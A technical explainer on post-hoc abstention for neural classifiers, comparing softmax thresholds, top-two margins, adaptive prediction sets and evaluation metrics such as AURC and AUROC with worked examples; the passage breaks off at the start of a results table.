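# Post-hoc abstention for neural classifiers: softmax thresholds, top-two margins, adaptive prediction sets and learned gates

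## What does it mean for a trained classifier to abstain?

Selective classification, known earlier as classification with a reject option, lets a classifier withhold its answer on inputs where it is likely to be wrong. The idea dates back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Refused inputs go to a fallback, often a human specialist or a larger, slower model. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank where a banker reviews the loan applications the model is unsure about and can ask for more documents. A classifier could avoid all errors by refusing every input, but it would then be useless. The fallback is also usually expensive, so the share of inputs the classifier handles itself directly determines the cost of running the whole system, as *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*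 (2019) points out.

### A predictor and a rule

A neural classifier with $C$ classes turns an input $x$ into $C$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$, the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$\sigma_k(z) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and therefore the largest softmax output. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Ordinary training does not guarantee that an output of 0.844 means an 84% chance of being right, and abstention mostly does not require this guarantee.

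A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is the ordinary classifier and $g$ is a rule that maps each input to 1 (accept) or 0 (refuse). The system outputs $f(x)$ when $g(x) = 1$ and no label otherwise. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this framework to deep networks, with a $g$ that accepts an input when its confidence score $\kappa(x)$ is at least a threshold $\theta$. Almost everyone since has built $g$ the same way.

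$$g_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Line up all inputs from most to least confident, and any threshold simply cuts the line at some point and accepts everything above the cut. So the score matters only through the order it puts inputs in. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 changes all the numbers, but once the threshold moves to match, it changes no decision. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, draw the practical consequence for calibration, the adjustment of confidence scores so that they match observed frequencies of being right. Calibration that only stretches or squeezes the scores does little for abstention, because it rarely changes the ranking. (Dividing the logits by a constant before softmax is a different operation. With three or more classes it can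 make two inputs swap places.)

Four methods for deciding whether to answer or abstain recur in the literature. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) rule scores an input by its largest softmax output. The top-two margin rule scores it by the gap between the two highest classes, measured in probabilities or logits. The adaptive prediction sets (APS) rule adds classes in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total reaches a calibrated level, and answers only if the set contains one label. A selection gate is a learned function that outputs how strongly the system should answer.

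For the three-class input above, the MSP is 0.844, the probability margin 0.730 and the logit margin 2. If the calibrated total for APS were 0.9, the set would contain two labels and the system would abstain. Cattelan and Silva (2023) note in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that MSP would be the optimal score if the softmax outputs were the true class probabilities (Chow's rule).

MSP, margins and APS are post-hoc because they need only the outputs of a trained network. SelectiveNet, the best-known selection gate, is not post-hoc in its original form, since it trains the gate and the classifier together. Comparing SelectiveNet with an MSP threshold on a different network therefore partly compares the two classifiers.

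### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a selective classifier. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs:

$$\phi(g) = \Pr[g(x) = 1], \qquad R(f, g) = \Pr[f(x) \ne y \mid g(x) = 1]$$

On a test set of $N$ labelled inputs, the estimates are simple counts:

$$\hat\phi = \frac{\text{inputs answered}}{N}, \qquad \hat R = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{inputs answered}}$$

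Selective risk equals the ordinary error rate at full coverage, but becomes zero divided by zero when the classifier abstains on every input. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) leaves it undefined in that case instead of setting it to zero. This seems right, because otherwise a rule that refuses every input would get a perfect score.

Someone deploying such a system can fix either risk or coverage and optimise the other. Maximising coverage under a risk limit requires labelled data, because the right threshold depends on which answers are wrong. Setting the threshold is easier when the goal is to minimise risk at a minimum coverage $c$, because it requires no labels. Pugnana and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which sorts the scores on a calibration set and cuts off the lowest fraction $1 - c$.

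The word "coverage" has a second meaning in papers on conformal prediction, the family of methods that includes APS. These methods output a set of labels for each input, and "coverage" is the probability that the set contains the true label. Here, *set coverage* means that probability, and *coverage* alone means the share of inputs answered. The two can differ widely. If a method puts two labels in every set and 95% of the sets contain the true label, its set coverage is 95%, but a system that answers only when the set contains exactly one label would have a coverage of zero.

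### Ten inputs

The string 1110111100 shows a classifier's results on ten test inputs, sorted from its most to its least confident prediction, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy at full coverage is 70%. In the table, the threshold moves down one input at a time. The last column gives the selective risk if the same seven right and three wrong answers were in the best possible order, with all the right answers first.

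| Coverage | Newest input | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten | Selective risk, best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | right | 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 16.7% | 10% | 0% |
| 70% | right | 1 | 14.3% | 10% | 0% |
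| 80% | right | 1 | 12.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 90% | wrong | 2 | 22.2% | 20% | 22.2% |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here, a stricter threshold that reduces coverage from 80% to 50% raises selective risk from 12.5% to 20%, because the fourth most confident prediction is wrong and makes up a larger share of the accepted group as that group shrinks. For the same reason, lowering the maximum allowed risk from 15% to 10% cuts the achievable coverage from 80% to 30%.

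Larger test sets usually give smoother curves. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plot the curve for MSP on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Risk falls steadily from about 29% at full coverage to about 6% at half coverage. But Cattelan and Silva show a real curve that runs backward, for EfficientNet-V2-XL, a highly accurate classifier for the photo benchmark ImageNet. With MSP as the score, its error rate never gets below 5%, and at low coverage it rises as the system refuses more.

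Geifman and colleagues proposed summarising the curve by the area under it, the AURC. With $R_k$ for the selective risk on the $k$ most confident inputs,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

and lower is better. For the ten inputs, the average of the selective-risk column is about 0.141. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the number a concrete meaning: it estimates the selective risk one should expect if somebody picked the target coverage uniformly at random.

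### The best possible curve

No confidence score can correct a wrong answer, so accuracy puts a limit on the curve. The ideal score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the classifier has accuracy $a$, the system can then answer a fraction $a$ of all inputs without a single error. Beyond that point all the right answers are already in, every further answer is wrong, and accuracy on the answered inputs is $a$ divided by coverage:

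$$\text{acc}^*(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & c \le a \\ a/c & c > a \end{cases}$$

This is the oracle curve. At 80% coverage, with $a = 0.7$, its accuracy is 87.5%, so the last column of the table shows an error of 12.5%. The example matches the oracle at 80% coverage and above, and falls short of it only between 40% and 70%.

Geifman and colleagues approximate the area under the oracle curve as $r + (1 - r)\ln(1 - r)$, where $r = 1 - a$ is the error rate. For ten inputs the approximation is crude, giving 0.050 where direct summation gives 0.065. Subtracting the oracle's area from the actual AURC gives the excess area, or E-AURC, which is $0.141 - 0.065 = 0.076$ in the example. A perfect ranking has an E-AURC of zero whatever the accuracy.

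The subtraction was meant to make classifiers of different accuracy comparable, but it only partly succeeds. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, consider two classifiers, one 20% accurate and the other 80%, that each give every input the same score. They are equally bad at detecting their own errors, yet their E-AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178. To correct this, Cattelan and Silva divide the excess by the excess that a random score would have. The result runs from 0 for the oracle to 1 for random ranking, and is 0.32 for the ten-input example.

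Even a very good score may not reach the oracle curve on real data. Rabanser and Papernot stress that the curve assumes there is no label noise. When an image is ambiguous or its label is random, it is impossible to tell from the input whether the answer will count as right.

### Why AURC and AUROC disagree

The other common measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The ten-input example has $7 \times 3 = 21$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer ranks higher in 17 of them, so AUROC is $17/21 \approx 0.81$.

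AUROC and AURC can rank models in opposite orders for two separate reasons. The simpler one is that AURC depends heavily on accuracy, while AUROC measures only how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two stock-picking models. One is right 95% of the time and assigns the same confidence to every prediction. The other is right only 40% of the time, but always gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. The accurate model has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AURC of 0.05. The inaccurate model has a better AUROC, 1, but a worse AURC (Galil and colleagues report 0.12, but the oracle formula above gives 0.23). An investor who can skip trades would want the inaccurate model, because it offers error-free picks on 40% of stocks, but one who has to act on every stock would want the accurate model.

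Because AUROC ignores accuracy, it can also improve when a classifier gets worse. Suppose the classifier in the ten-input example got the eighth input wrong too, with all scores unchanged, giving 1110111000. AURC rises from 0.141 to 0.174, as it should, but AUROC improves from 0.81 to 0.875 because the extra error ranks below every correct prediction. Galil and colleagues, who defend AUROC, reply that this is likely only in artificial models, since a network that changed its prediction would normally change its score as well. That is probably true of a single network, but it is less reassuring for comparisons between networks trained in different ways, for which *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* recommends AURC.

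The other reason is where the errors fall in the confidence ranking, which matters even when accuracy is identical. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC is a weighted average of errors, with weights of $-\ln(1 - G)$, where $G$ is the input's confidence percentile. The weights average 1 but have no upper limit. An error at the median weighs 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile weighs 4.6. In the ten-input example, the single error in fourth place accounts for 78% of the AURC. Moving it to first place (0111111100) raises AURC to 0.324, which is worse than the 0.30 average for a random order. AUROC for the same list is 0.67, well above chance.

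Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this weighting as a defect. Their alternative replaces selective risk with the share of *all* inputs that the system answers wrongly, which is the fifth column of the table. The area under that curve is the AUGRC. For the ten inputs it is 0.10, and moving the confident error to first place raises it only to 0.13. It also has a closed form in terms of accuracy and AUROC:

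$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot a(1 - a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$$

(The formula gives 0.085 for the example, because it treats the curve as continuous and ten steps are coarse. The difference shrinks in proportion to the size of the test set.)

When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching the metric from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark, one method scored better on AURC than another despite being less accurate and worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. The better method made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones were enough to give it the worse AURC. Those images turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring faults in the labels. Its weighting would suit the unusual user who is as likely to run a system at 5% coverage as at 95%.

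When several post-hoc rules are applied to the same network and leave its predictions unchanged, accuracy is fixed. E-AURC then ranks the rules in the same order as AURC, and AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC, but the AURC and AUROC rankings can still differ.

Ties also cause problems, because networks often give many inputs the same score, especially 0 or 1, and a threshold cannot separate them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that an earlier AURC implementation counted each tied input as its own step, so the curve between distinct scores depended on an arbitrary order. Gogulapati avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. The problem is worst when the score is the size of a prediction set, which is always a whole number. A rule based on set size alone has only a few real operating points,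 even if the software draws a smooth curve through them.

When the risk-coverage curves of two rules cross, the area under each curve is not enough to choose between them. Galil and colleagues found that EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than a smaller model, ViT-B/32-SAM. But ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL with an MSP threshold does so at none. For an application that needs 95% accuracy, the useful figure is the largest coverage at which a rule reaches it.

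## How does a threshold on the largest softmax probability decide?

Under the MSP rule, the classifier answers when its largest softmax output reaches a threshold. The argument for this rule is based on an older result about a decision-maker who knows the true class probabilities.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs $d$. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $k$. Answering $k$ is wrong with probability $1 - \eta_k(x)$, which is therefore also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, and abstaining costs $d$ whatever the class turns out to be. So the system should answer exactly when

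$$1 - \max_k \eta_k(x) \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_k \eta_k(x) \ge 1 - d.$$

This is Chow's rule. If an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $d = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.8. For an input whose top class has a true probability of 0.844, answering has an expected loss of 0.156, which is less than 0.2, so the system should answer. With $d = 0.1$ it should abstain. If the two expected losses are equal, either choice is optimal. With $C$ classes, the top class has a probability of at least $1/C$, so abstaining can lower the expected loss only if $d$ is below $1 - 1/C$, which is 0.5 for two classes.

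*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with an abstention cost that varies by input, which changes only the threshold. Unequal costs for different errors are a bigger problem for MSP. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected cost of the best answer exceeds $d$. Suppose a missed tumour has a cost of 10 and a false alarm has a cost of 1. If a scan is healthy with probability 92%, answering "healthy" has an expected cost of 0.8. If a scan shows a tumour with probability 92%, answering "tumour" has an expected cost of 0.08. The largest probability is the same in both cases, so any threshold on it treats both scans alike.

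Chow's rule doesn't need the exact probability, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with an abstention cost of 0.2, top-class probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above 0.8.

### The same order at every coverage

It is often hard to assign a penalty to abstention, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, already considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, which requires no such penalty.

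If the probabilities are exact, this version leads to the same ranking. The selective risk of a group of accepted inputs is the average of $1 - \max_k \eta_k(x)$ over the group. Suppose the system accepts an input with a top probability of 0.7 and refuses an equally common one with 0.9. Swapping the two lowers the risk and leaves coverage unchanged. No such swap can lower the risk once every accepted input has a top probability at least as high as every refused one, so ranking inputs by top probability and accepting from the top gives the lowest risk at any coverage.

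*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves this, and proves the same for maximizing coverage under a risk limit. When several inputs tie at the threshold, hitting the target exactly can require accepting some of them at random. The result also holds for a mediocre classifier, as long as the list ranks inputs by the true probability that the classifier's answer is right.

A risk limit of 5% can allow a threshold below 0.95, because the limit applies to the average error over the answered inputs. For example, if five equally common inputs have top probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.70, the first four have error probabilities of 1%, 3%, 7% and 9%. These average 5%, so the system can answer all four. With a threshold of 0.95, it would answer only the first two, at a risk of 2%.

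### From true probabilities to softmax outputs

MSP is Chow's rule with the network's estimate $\sigma_k$ in place of the true probability $\eta_k$. The usual training objective gives some reason to accept this substitute. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log \sigma_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, argue that because this pushes up the correct class's score, the top score works as a measure of relative confidence. A stronger argument applies to an idealised network. Averaged over the labels an input could have, the loss is $-\sum_k \eta_k \log \sigma_k$, which is lowest when $\sigma = \eta$, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the MSP rule would become Chow's rule.

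Once a network trained on finite data classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by scaling up all its logits. This pushes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) towards 1 without adding any information about which new inputs the network will get wrong.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show how errors in the estimated probabilities can make a single threshold decide wrongly. In their example, two classes overlap, and within the overlap the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts some inputs that Chow's rule would refuse and refuses others that it would accept. Raising or lowering the threshold fixes one of these mistakes and worsens the other. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class. On remote-sensing images of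 farmland with five crop and soil classes, this gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates of up to 20%, both for a nearest-neighbour classifier and for a small neural network. But they set the thresholds on the test data, which favours five adjustable thresholds over one, so it's unclear how much of the gain would carry over to new images.

### From zip codes to ImageNet

In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network to read handwritten zip code digits from US mail, and reduced its error rate to 1% by refusing to classify about 9% of them. The network had no softmax layer. Its ten output units learned to produce +1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. LeCun and colleagues accepted an answer only if the highest output was above one threshold, the second-highest was below another, and the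 gap between them exceeded a third threshold. On the full test set, which also included printed digits, the error rate was 3.4% with no refusals and 1% with 5.7% refused. The thresholds were tuned on the same test set, so these figures somewhat overstate the network's performance.

Cordella, De Stefano and colleagues (1995), in *A Method for Improving Classification Reliability of Multi-layer Perceptrons*, proposed a rejection option for trained networks of any size or layout. The user supplies a function that rates each mix of right answers, errors and refusals, and the method picks the threshold that maximises that function. They tested the method on about 300,000 characters.

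The standard reference for deep networks is Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They split each network's test answers into right and wrong and measured how well MSP separated the two groups. The table gives four of their results.

| Task | Error rate | Average MSP of wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 |
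| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | 11.9% | 74% | 0.82 |

The following year Geifman and El-Yaniv used MSP, which they called softmax response, in a paper mainly about setting a threshold that guarantees an error rate. They described the score as neural-network folklore and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units in a network, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the variance of the predicted class's output as a measure of uncertainty.

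On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, MSP and Monte Carlo dropout gave nearly identical risk-coverage curves. On ImageNet, MSP was clearly better. At 60% coverage, its top-1 error (the share of answered images where the network's first choice was wrong) was about 10%, against more than 20% for Monte Carlo dropout. MSP also took much less computation, since it needs only one pass through the network. The comparison was small and used dropout only in the last fully connected layer, and much larger benchmarks have followed.

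### Overconfident but well ordered

A threshold on the MSP can separate right answers from wrong ones even when the network is badly overconfident about its errors. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, the CIFAR-10 network gave its wrong answers an average MSP of 80%, as if four out of five of them were right. But right answers tended to score even higher, so a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. If all right answers scored above 0.99 and all wrong ones between 0.70 and 0.98, a threshold of 0.985 would separate them perfectly.

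It's less clear why right answers score higher than wrong ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv looked at the second-to-last layer of a digit classifier. When the network answered "8", the layer's active units responded much more strongly, on average, if the answer was right than if it was wrong. They offered this as intuition and knew of no rigorous explanation.

Overconfidence does matter when someone sets the threshold directly from the costs. In the extreme case above, an abstention cost of 0.2 would give a threshold of 0.8, which would let through every error scoring between 0.80 and 0.98. Choosing the threshold from results on a labelled calibration set avoids this problem, and recalibrating the scores reduces it, but neither does much to improve a bad ranking of the inputs. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling (dividing the logits by a constant) to three networks on CIFAR-100,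 the scores matched observed accuracy much better, but the distance from the oracle curve barely changed. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because it changes how the inputs are ranked.

### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

A ranking can fail by giving high scores to errors or low scores to right answers, and these failures have very different practical consequences. Imagine two networks that each answer 1,000 inputs, with 900 right and 100 wrong. Network A scores 10 of its errors above all the right answers and the other 90 below all the right answers. Network B makes no confident errors, but it scores 90 of its right answers below all 100 errors. Both have an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.90.

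| Inputs answered | Selective risk, network A | Selective risk, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0% |
| 500 | 2% | 0% |
| 810 | 1.2% | 0% |
| 910 | 1.1% | 11% |

Network A's error rate never falls below 1.1%, however strict the threshold, and a very strict threshold raises it. Network B can answer 81% of inputs without an error, but lowering the threshold further lets in all its errors before any of the remaining right answers. Network A's confident errors rule it out for a user who needs an error rate below 1%, while network B's hesitant right answers only reduce its coverage. A user who needs to answer 91% of inputs should prefer network A.

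Some confident errors come from faults in the data. LeCun and colleagues attributed about a quarter of their network's test errors to wrong labels, and about half to digits that an earlier processing step had cut out badly.

Other confident errors may be detectable from information that MSP leaves out. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) start from the features, the numbers that a network's last layer turns into logits. They note that MSP in ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 features, is insensitive to small changes in 767 of the 768 possible directions. Any smooth score that reduces 768 numbers to one has the same property, and Shin and Kim treat it only as a clue about where to look for missing information.

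Their experiments are better evidence. They measured how far an input's features lie from those of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, after removing the directions in which features vary most. They then combined this distance with MSP. On altered or unusual images, the combination matched or beat MSP on E-AURC in 382 of 385 tests, but most gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was relatively weak, and only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on ViT-B/16. The method also can't flag a misclassified image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

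### Entropy and the maximum logit

MSP ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Softmax entropy takes this into account:

$$H(\sigma) = -\sum_k \sigma_k \log_2 \sigma_k$$

Low entropy means high confidence. Hellman and Raviv (1970) proved in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that, if the probabilities are exact and the answer is the most probable class, the chance of error is at most half the entropy in bits. This is only an upper limit, so an input with lower entropy can still have a higher chance of error. Suppose input A has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes, while input B has 0.7 for one class and 0.01 for each of 30 others. A's entropy is 0.97 bits and B's is 2.35, so A ranks as safer. But if the probabilities are exact, A's answer is wrong 40% of the time and B's only 30%. B's entropy is higher because it has many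 unlikely alternatives, but their number doesn't affect whether the top answer is right.

With estimated probabilities, the spread might still carry a useful signal. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) reports the common criticism that MSP neglects this tail, and describes an alternative called DOCTOR, which adds up the squares of all the softmax outputs. DOCTOR sides with entropy on the two inputs above, scoring A at 0.52 and B at 0.49. (With only two classes, all three scores produce the same ranking.)

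In practice the differences seem small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax outputs from a uniform distribution, which ranks inputs exactly as entropy does, and found that its results correlated highly with MSP's. Feng and colleagues found that MSP did better than entropy on networks trained for selective classification. In Shin and Kim's tests on altered and unusual images, DOCTOR's average AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 0.851, and MSP's was 0.854.

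The maximum logit is the network's largest raw score, before softmax. (Feng and colleagues sometimes write "max logit" when they mean MSP.) The two are related by

$$\log \max_k \sigma_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The maximum logit drops the second term, and with it all information about the competing classes. Logits of 10, 9.9 and 0 give a maximum logit of 10 but an MSP of only 0.525, because the top two classes are almost tied. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 give a maximum logit of 5 and an MSP of 0.987. The maximum logit therefore ranks a near-tie above a clear winner. MSP does not depend on the overall level of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the softmax outputs unchanged.

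That level could be informative if unfamiliar inputs produced low scores for every class. But Shin and Kim found the maximum logit clearly worse than MSP at detecting errors, with an average AUROC of 0.802 against 0.854 on ViT-B/16 and 0.785 against 0.832 on EfficientNet-B4. These averages come from altered and unusual images, and the gap on ordinary test images could differ. The images also all belonged to classes the networks knew, so the result is a poor guide to how well the maximum logit detects inputs from no known class.

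## What changes when the score is the gap between the top two classes?

A margin score measures how far the top class is ahead of the runner-up. Write $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for an input's logits in descending order, and $\sigma_{(1)}, \sigma_{(2)}, \dots$ for the matching softmax outputs. The probability margin and the logit margin are

$$m_\sigma = \sigma_{(1)} - \sigma_{(2)}, \qquad m_z = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}.$$

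The network still predicts the same class for every input, so switching from MSP to a margin can only change what Rabanser and Papernot call the ranking error.

Softmax divides every class's exponential by the same sum, and that sum cancels in a ratio. The logit margin is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the top two probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\sigma_{(1)}}{\sigma_{(2)}} = \log\frac{e^{z_{(1)}}}{e^{z_{(2)}}} = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = m_z.$$

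A logit margin of 2 means that the top class has $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability of the runner-up, whatever the probabilities of the other classes. The probability margin is therefore $m_\sigma = \sigma_{(1)}(1 - e^{-m_z})$, which is MSP multiplied by a factor that grows with the logit margin. If one input has both a higher MSP and a higher logit margin than another, it also has a higher probability margin.

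The two margins can still rank inputs differently. With twelve classes, suppose input C has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 for its top two classes and 0.02 for each of the other ten, while input D has 0.25 and 0.10 for its top two and 0.065 for each of the others. C has the larger probability margin (0.20 against 0.15), but D has the larger logit margin (0.92 against 0.51).

### Two classes, one ranking

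With two classes, the top class has probability $p$ and the other has $1 - p$. The margins become

$$m_\sigma = 2p - 1, \qquad m_z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With two classes, the probability margin and the logit margin both rise strictly with the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so all three scores rank inputs in the same order. An MSP threshold of 0.9 accepts the same inputs as a probability margin threshold of 0.8 or a logit margin threshold of about 2.2. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) notes this equivalence for Waterbirds, an image benchmark with two classes of bird.

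The one practical difference is rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, MSP rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin passes about 17, so inputs above that point tie on MSP but can still be ranked by logit margin.

### Where MSP and the margins disagree

A six-class network might assign input A probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 for the top two classes and 0.005 for each of the other four. It might assign input B 0.45 for the top class and 0.11 for each of the other five.

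| Score | Input A | Input B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Probability margin | 0.02 | 0.34 | B |
| Logit margin | 0.04 | 1.41 | B |

A's probability is split almost evenly between two classes, while B has one clear top class and five others with equal, lower probabilities. If these are the true probabilities, the answer for A is wrong 50% of the time and the answer for B 55%. In that case MSP ranks A and B correctly, as Chow's rule implies, and both margins reverse the order. A margin can beat MSP only when the network's estimates are wrong in a way that the margin happens to correct. For example, if the network gave too much probability to B's five other classes, and B's top class really had a probability of 0.70, B should rank first.

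A short identity shows exactly where MSP and the logit margin differ. Let $L$ be the total probability of the third class and everything below it (the tail). Then

$$\log\frac{\sigma_{(1)}}{1 - \sigma_{(1)}} = m_z - \log\left(1 + \frac{L}{\sigma_{(2)}}\right).$$

The left side rises with MSP, so ranking inputs by MSP is the same as ranking them by the logit margin minus a deduction for the tail. For A, the deduction is only 0.04, which leaves 0. For B, it is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, which leaves −0.20 and puts B second. Which score to use depends on whether the network's tail probabilities can be trusted at all.

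In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) derive a matching result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about the best way to decide between two hypotheses, which here are that the network's answer is right and that it is wrong. They show that when MSP equals the true probability of a right answer, and is therefore optimal, the logit margin is also approximately optimal if the tail is much smaller than the runner-up's probability. A meets this condition because its tail is 1/24 of the runner-up's probability, but B does not because its tail is four times the runner-up's probability.

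### Dividing the logits by a temperature

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. People usually choose $T$ on a calibration set by minimising the cross-entropy loss.

The logit margin becomes $m_z / T$ for every input, so its ranking never changes. MSP becomes

$$\text{MSP}(z/T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)})/T}}.$$

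The sum has a term for every losing class, and lowering $T$ shrinks the terms for distant classes faster than the term for the runner-up. At $T = 0.5$, softmax in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A has an MSP of $0.25 / 0.4805 \approx 0.52$, and B has $0.2025 / 0.263 \approx 0.77$. B overtakes A once the temperature falls below about 0.86. Raising $T$ to 2 keeps A ahead, with 0.42 against 0.29.

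The probability margin is also sensitive to temperature, because it contains MSP as a factor. At $T = 0.4$, the twelve-class inputs C and D swap ranks, with probability margins of 0.56 and 0.62.

As $T$ approaches zero, only the runner-up's term matters, and the MSP ranking approaches the logit-margin ranking. Cattelan and Silva derive this result. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) also derive it in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* and prove the same for entropy and DOCTOR. Tuning the temperature for the best risk-coverage curve therefore means choosing from a family that has plain MSP at $T = 1$ and the logit margin as its limit when $T$ approaches zero.

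### Changing the finished score

Some calibration methods adjust the final confidence score rather than the logits. A strictly increasing adjustment, such as an increasing logistic curve fitted to the maximum softmax probability (MSP), doesn't change how inputs are ranked by confidence.

Binning, by contrast, groups similar scores and replaces each with the observed accuracy of its group, which creates ties. With ten bins, a threshold has at most ten useful positions. If a higher-scoring bin has a lower observed accuracy than a lower-scoring one, binning also reverses their order.

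Applying a strictly increasing function to the finished score doesn't change the order of inputs. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Score, Two Decisions* that applying one to each class's score *before* the subtraction can change that order, even though it never changes which class comes first. For example, scores of 10 and 9 have a gap of 1, and scores of 3 and 1 have a gap of 2. Squaring the scores changes the gaps to 19 and 8, so the first input now has the larger gap.

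### Eighty-four ImageNet classifiers

To find out how often MSP can be improved in practice, Cattelan and Silva tested 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned each method on 5,000 images, tested it on another 45,000, and repeated this with ten random splits. Besides MSP, the two margins and temperature scaling, they tried a new score based on what they call p-norm normalisation. It subtracts the mean logit $\mu$, divides by the size of what remains, and takes the largest entry:

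$$\kappa_p = \max_k \frac{z_k - \mu}{\lVert z - \mu \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Dividing all logits by one shared temperature leaves this score unchanged. The norm differs from input to input, so dividing by it acts like a separate temperature for each input and can change their ranking. The only number to tune is $p$. Cattelan and Silva tried whole numbers from 0 to 10, kept the one with the lowest AURC, and used MSP instead when the new score gave no clear improvement. The best value was usually 5 or 6. With $p = 5$, input A scores 0.87 and input B scores 0.9997, so this score ranks B above A, as the margins do.

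After centring, most of ImageNet's 1,000 logits are close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the norm once raised to a high power. A strong third or fourth class still affects the norm, whereas the logit margin depends only on the top two classes.

The table gives AUROC for six of the networks.

| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Logit margin | p-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
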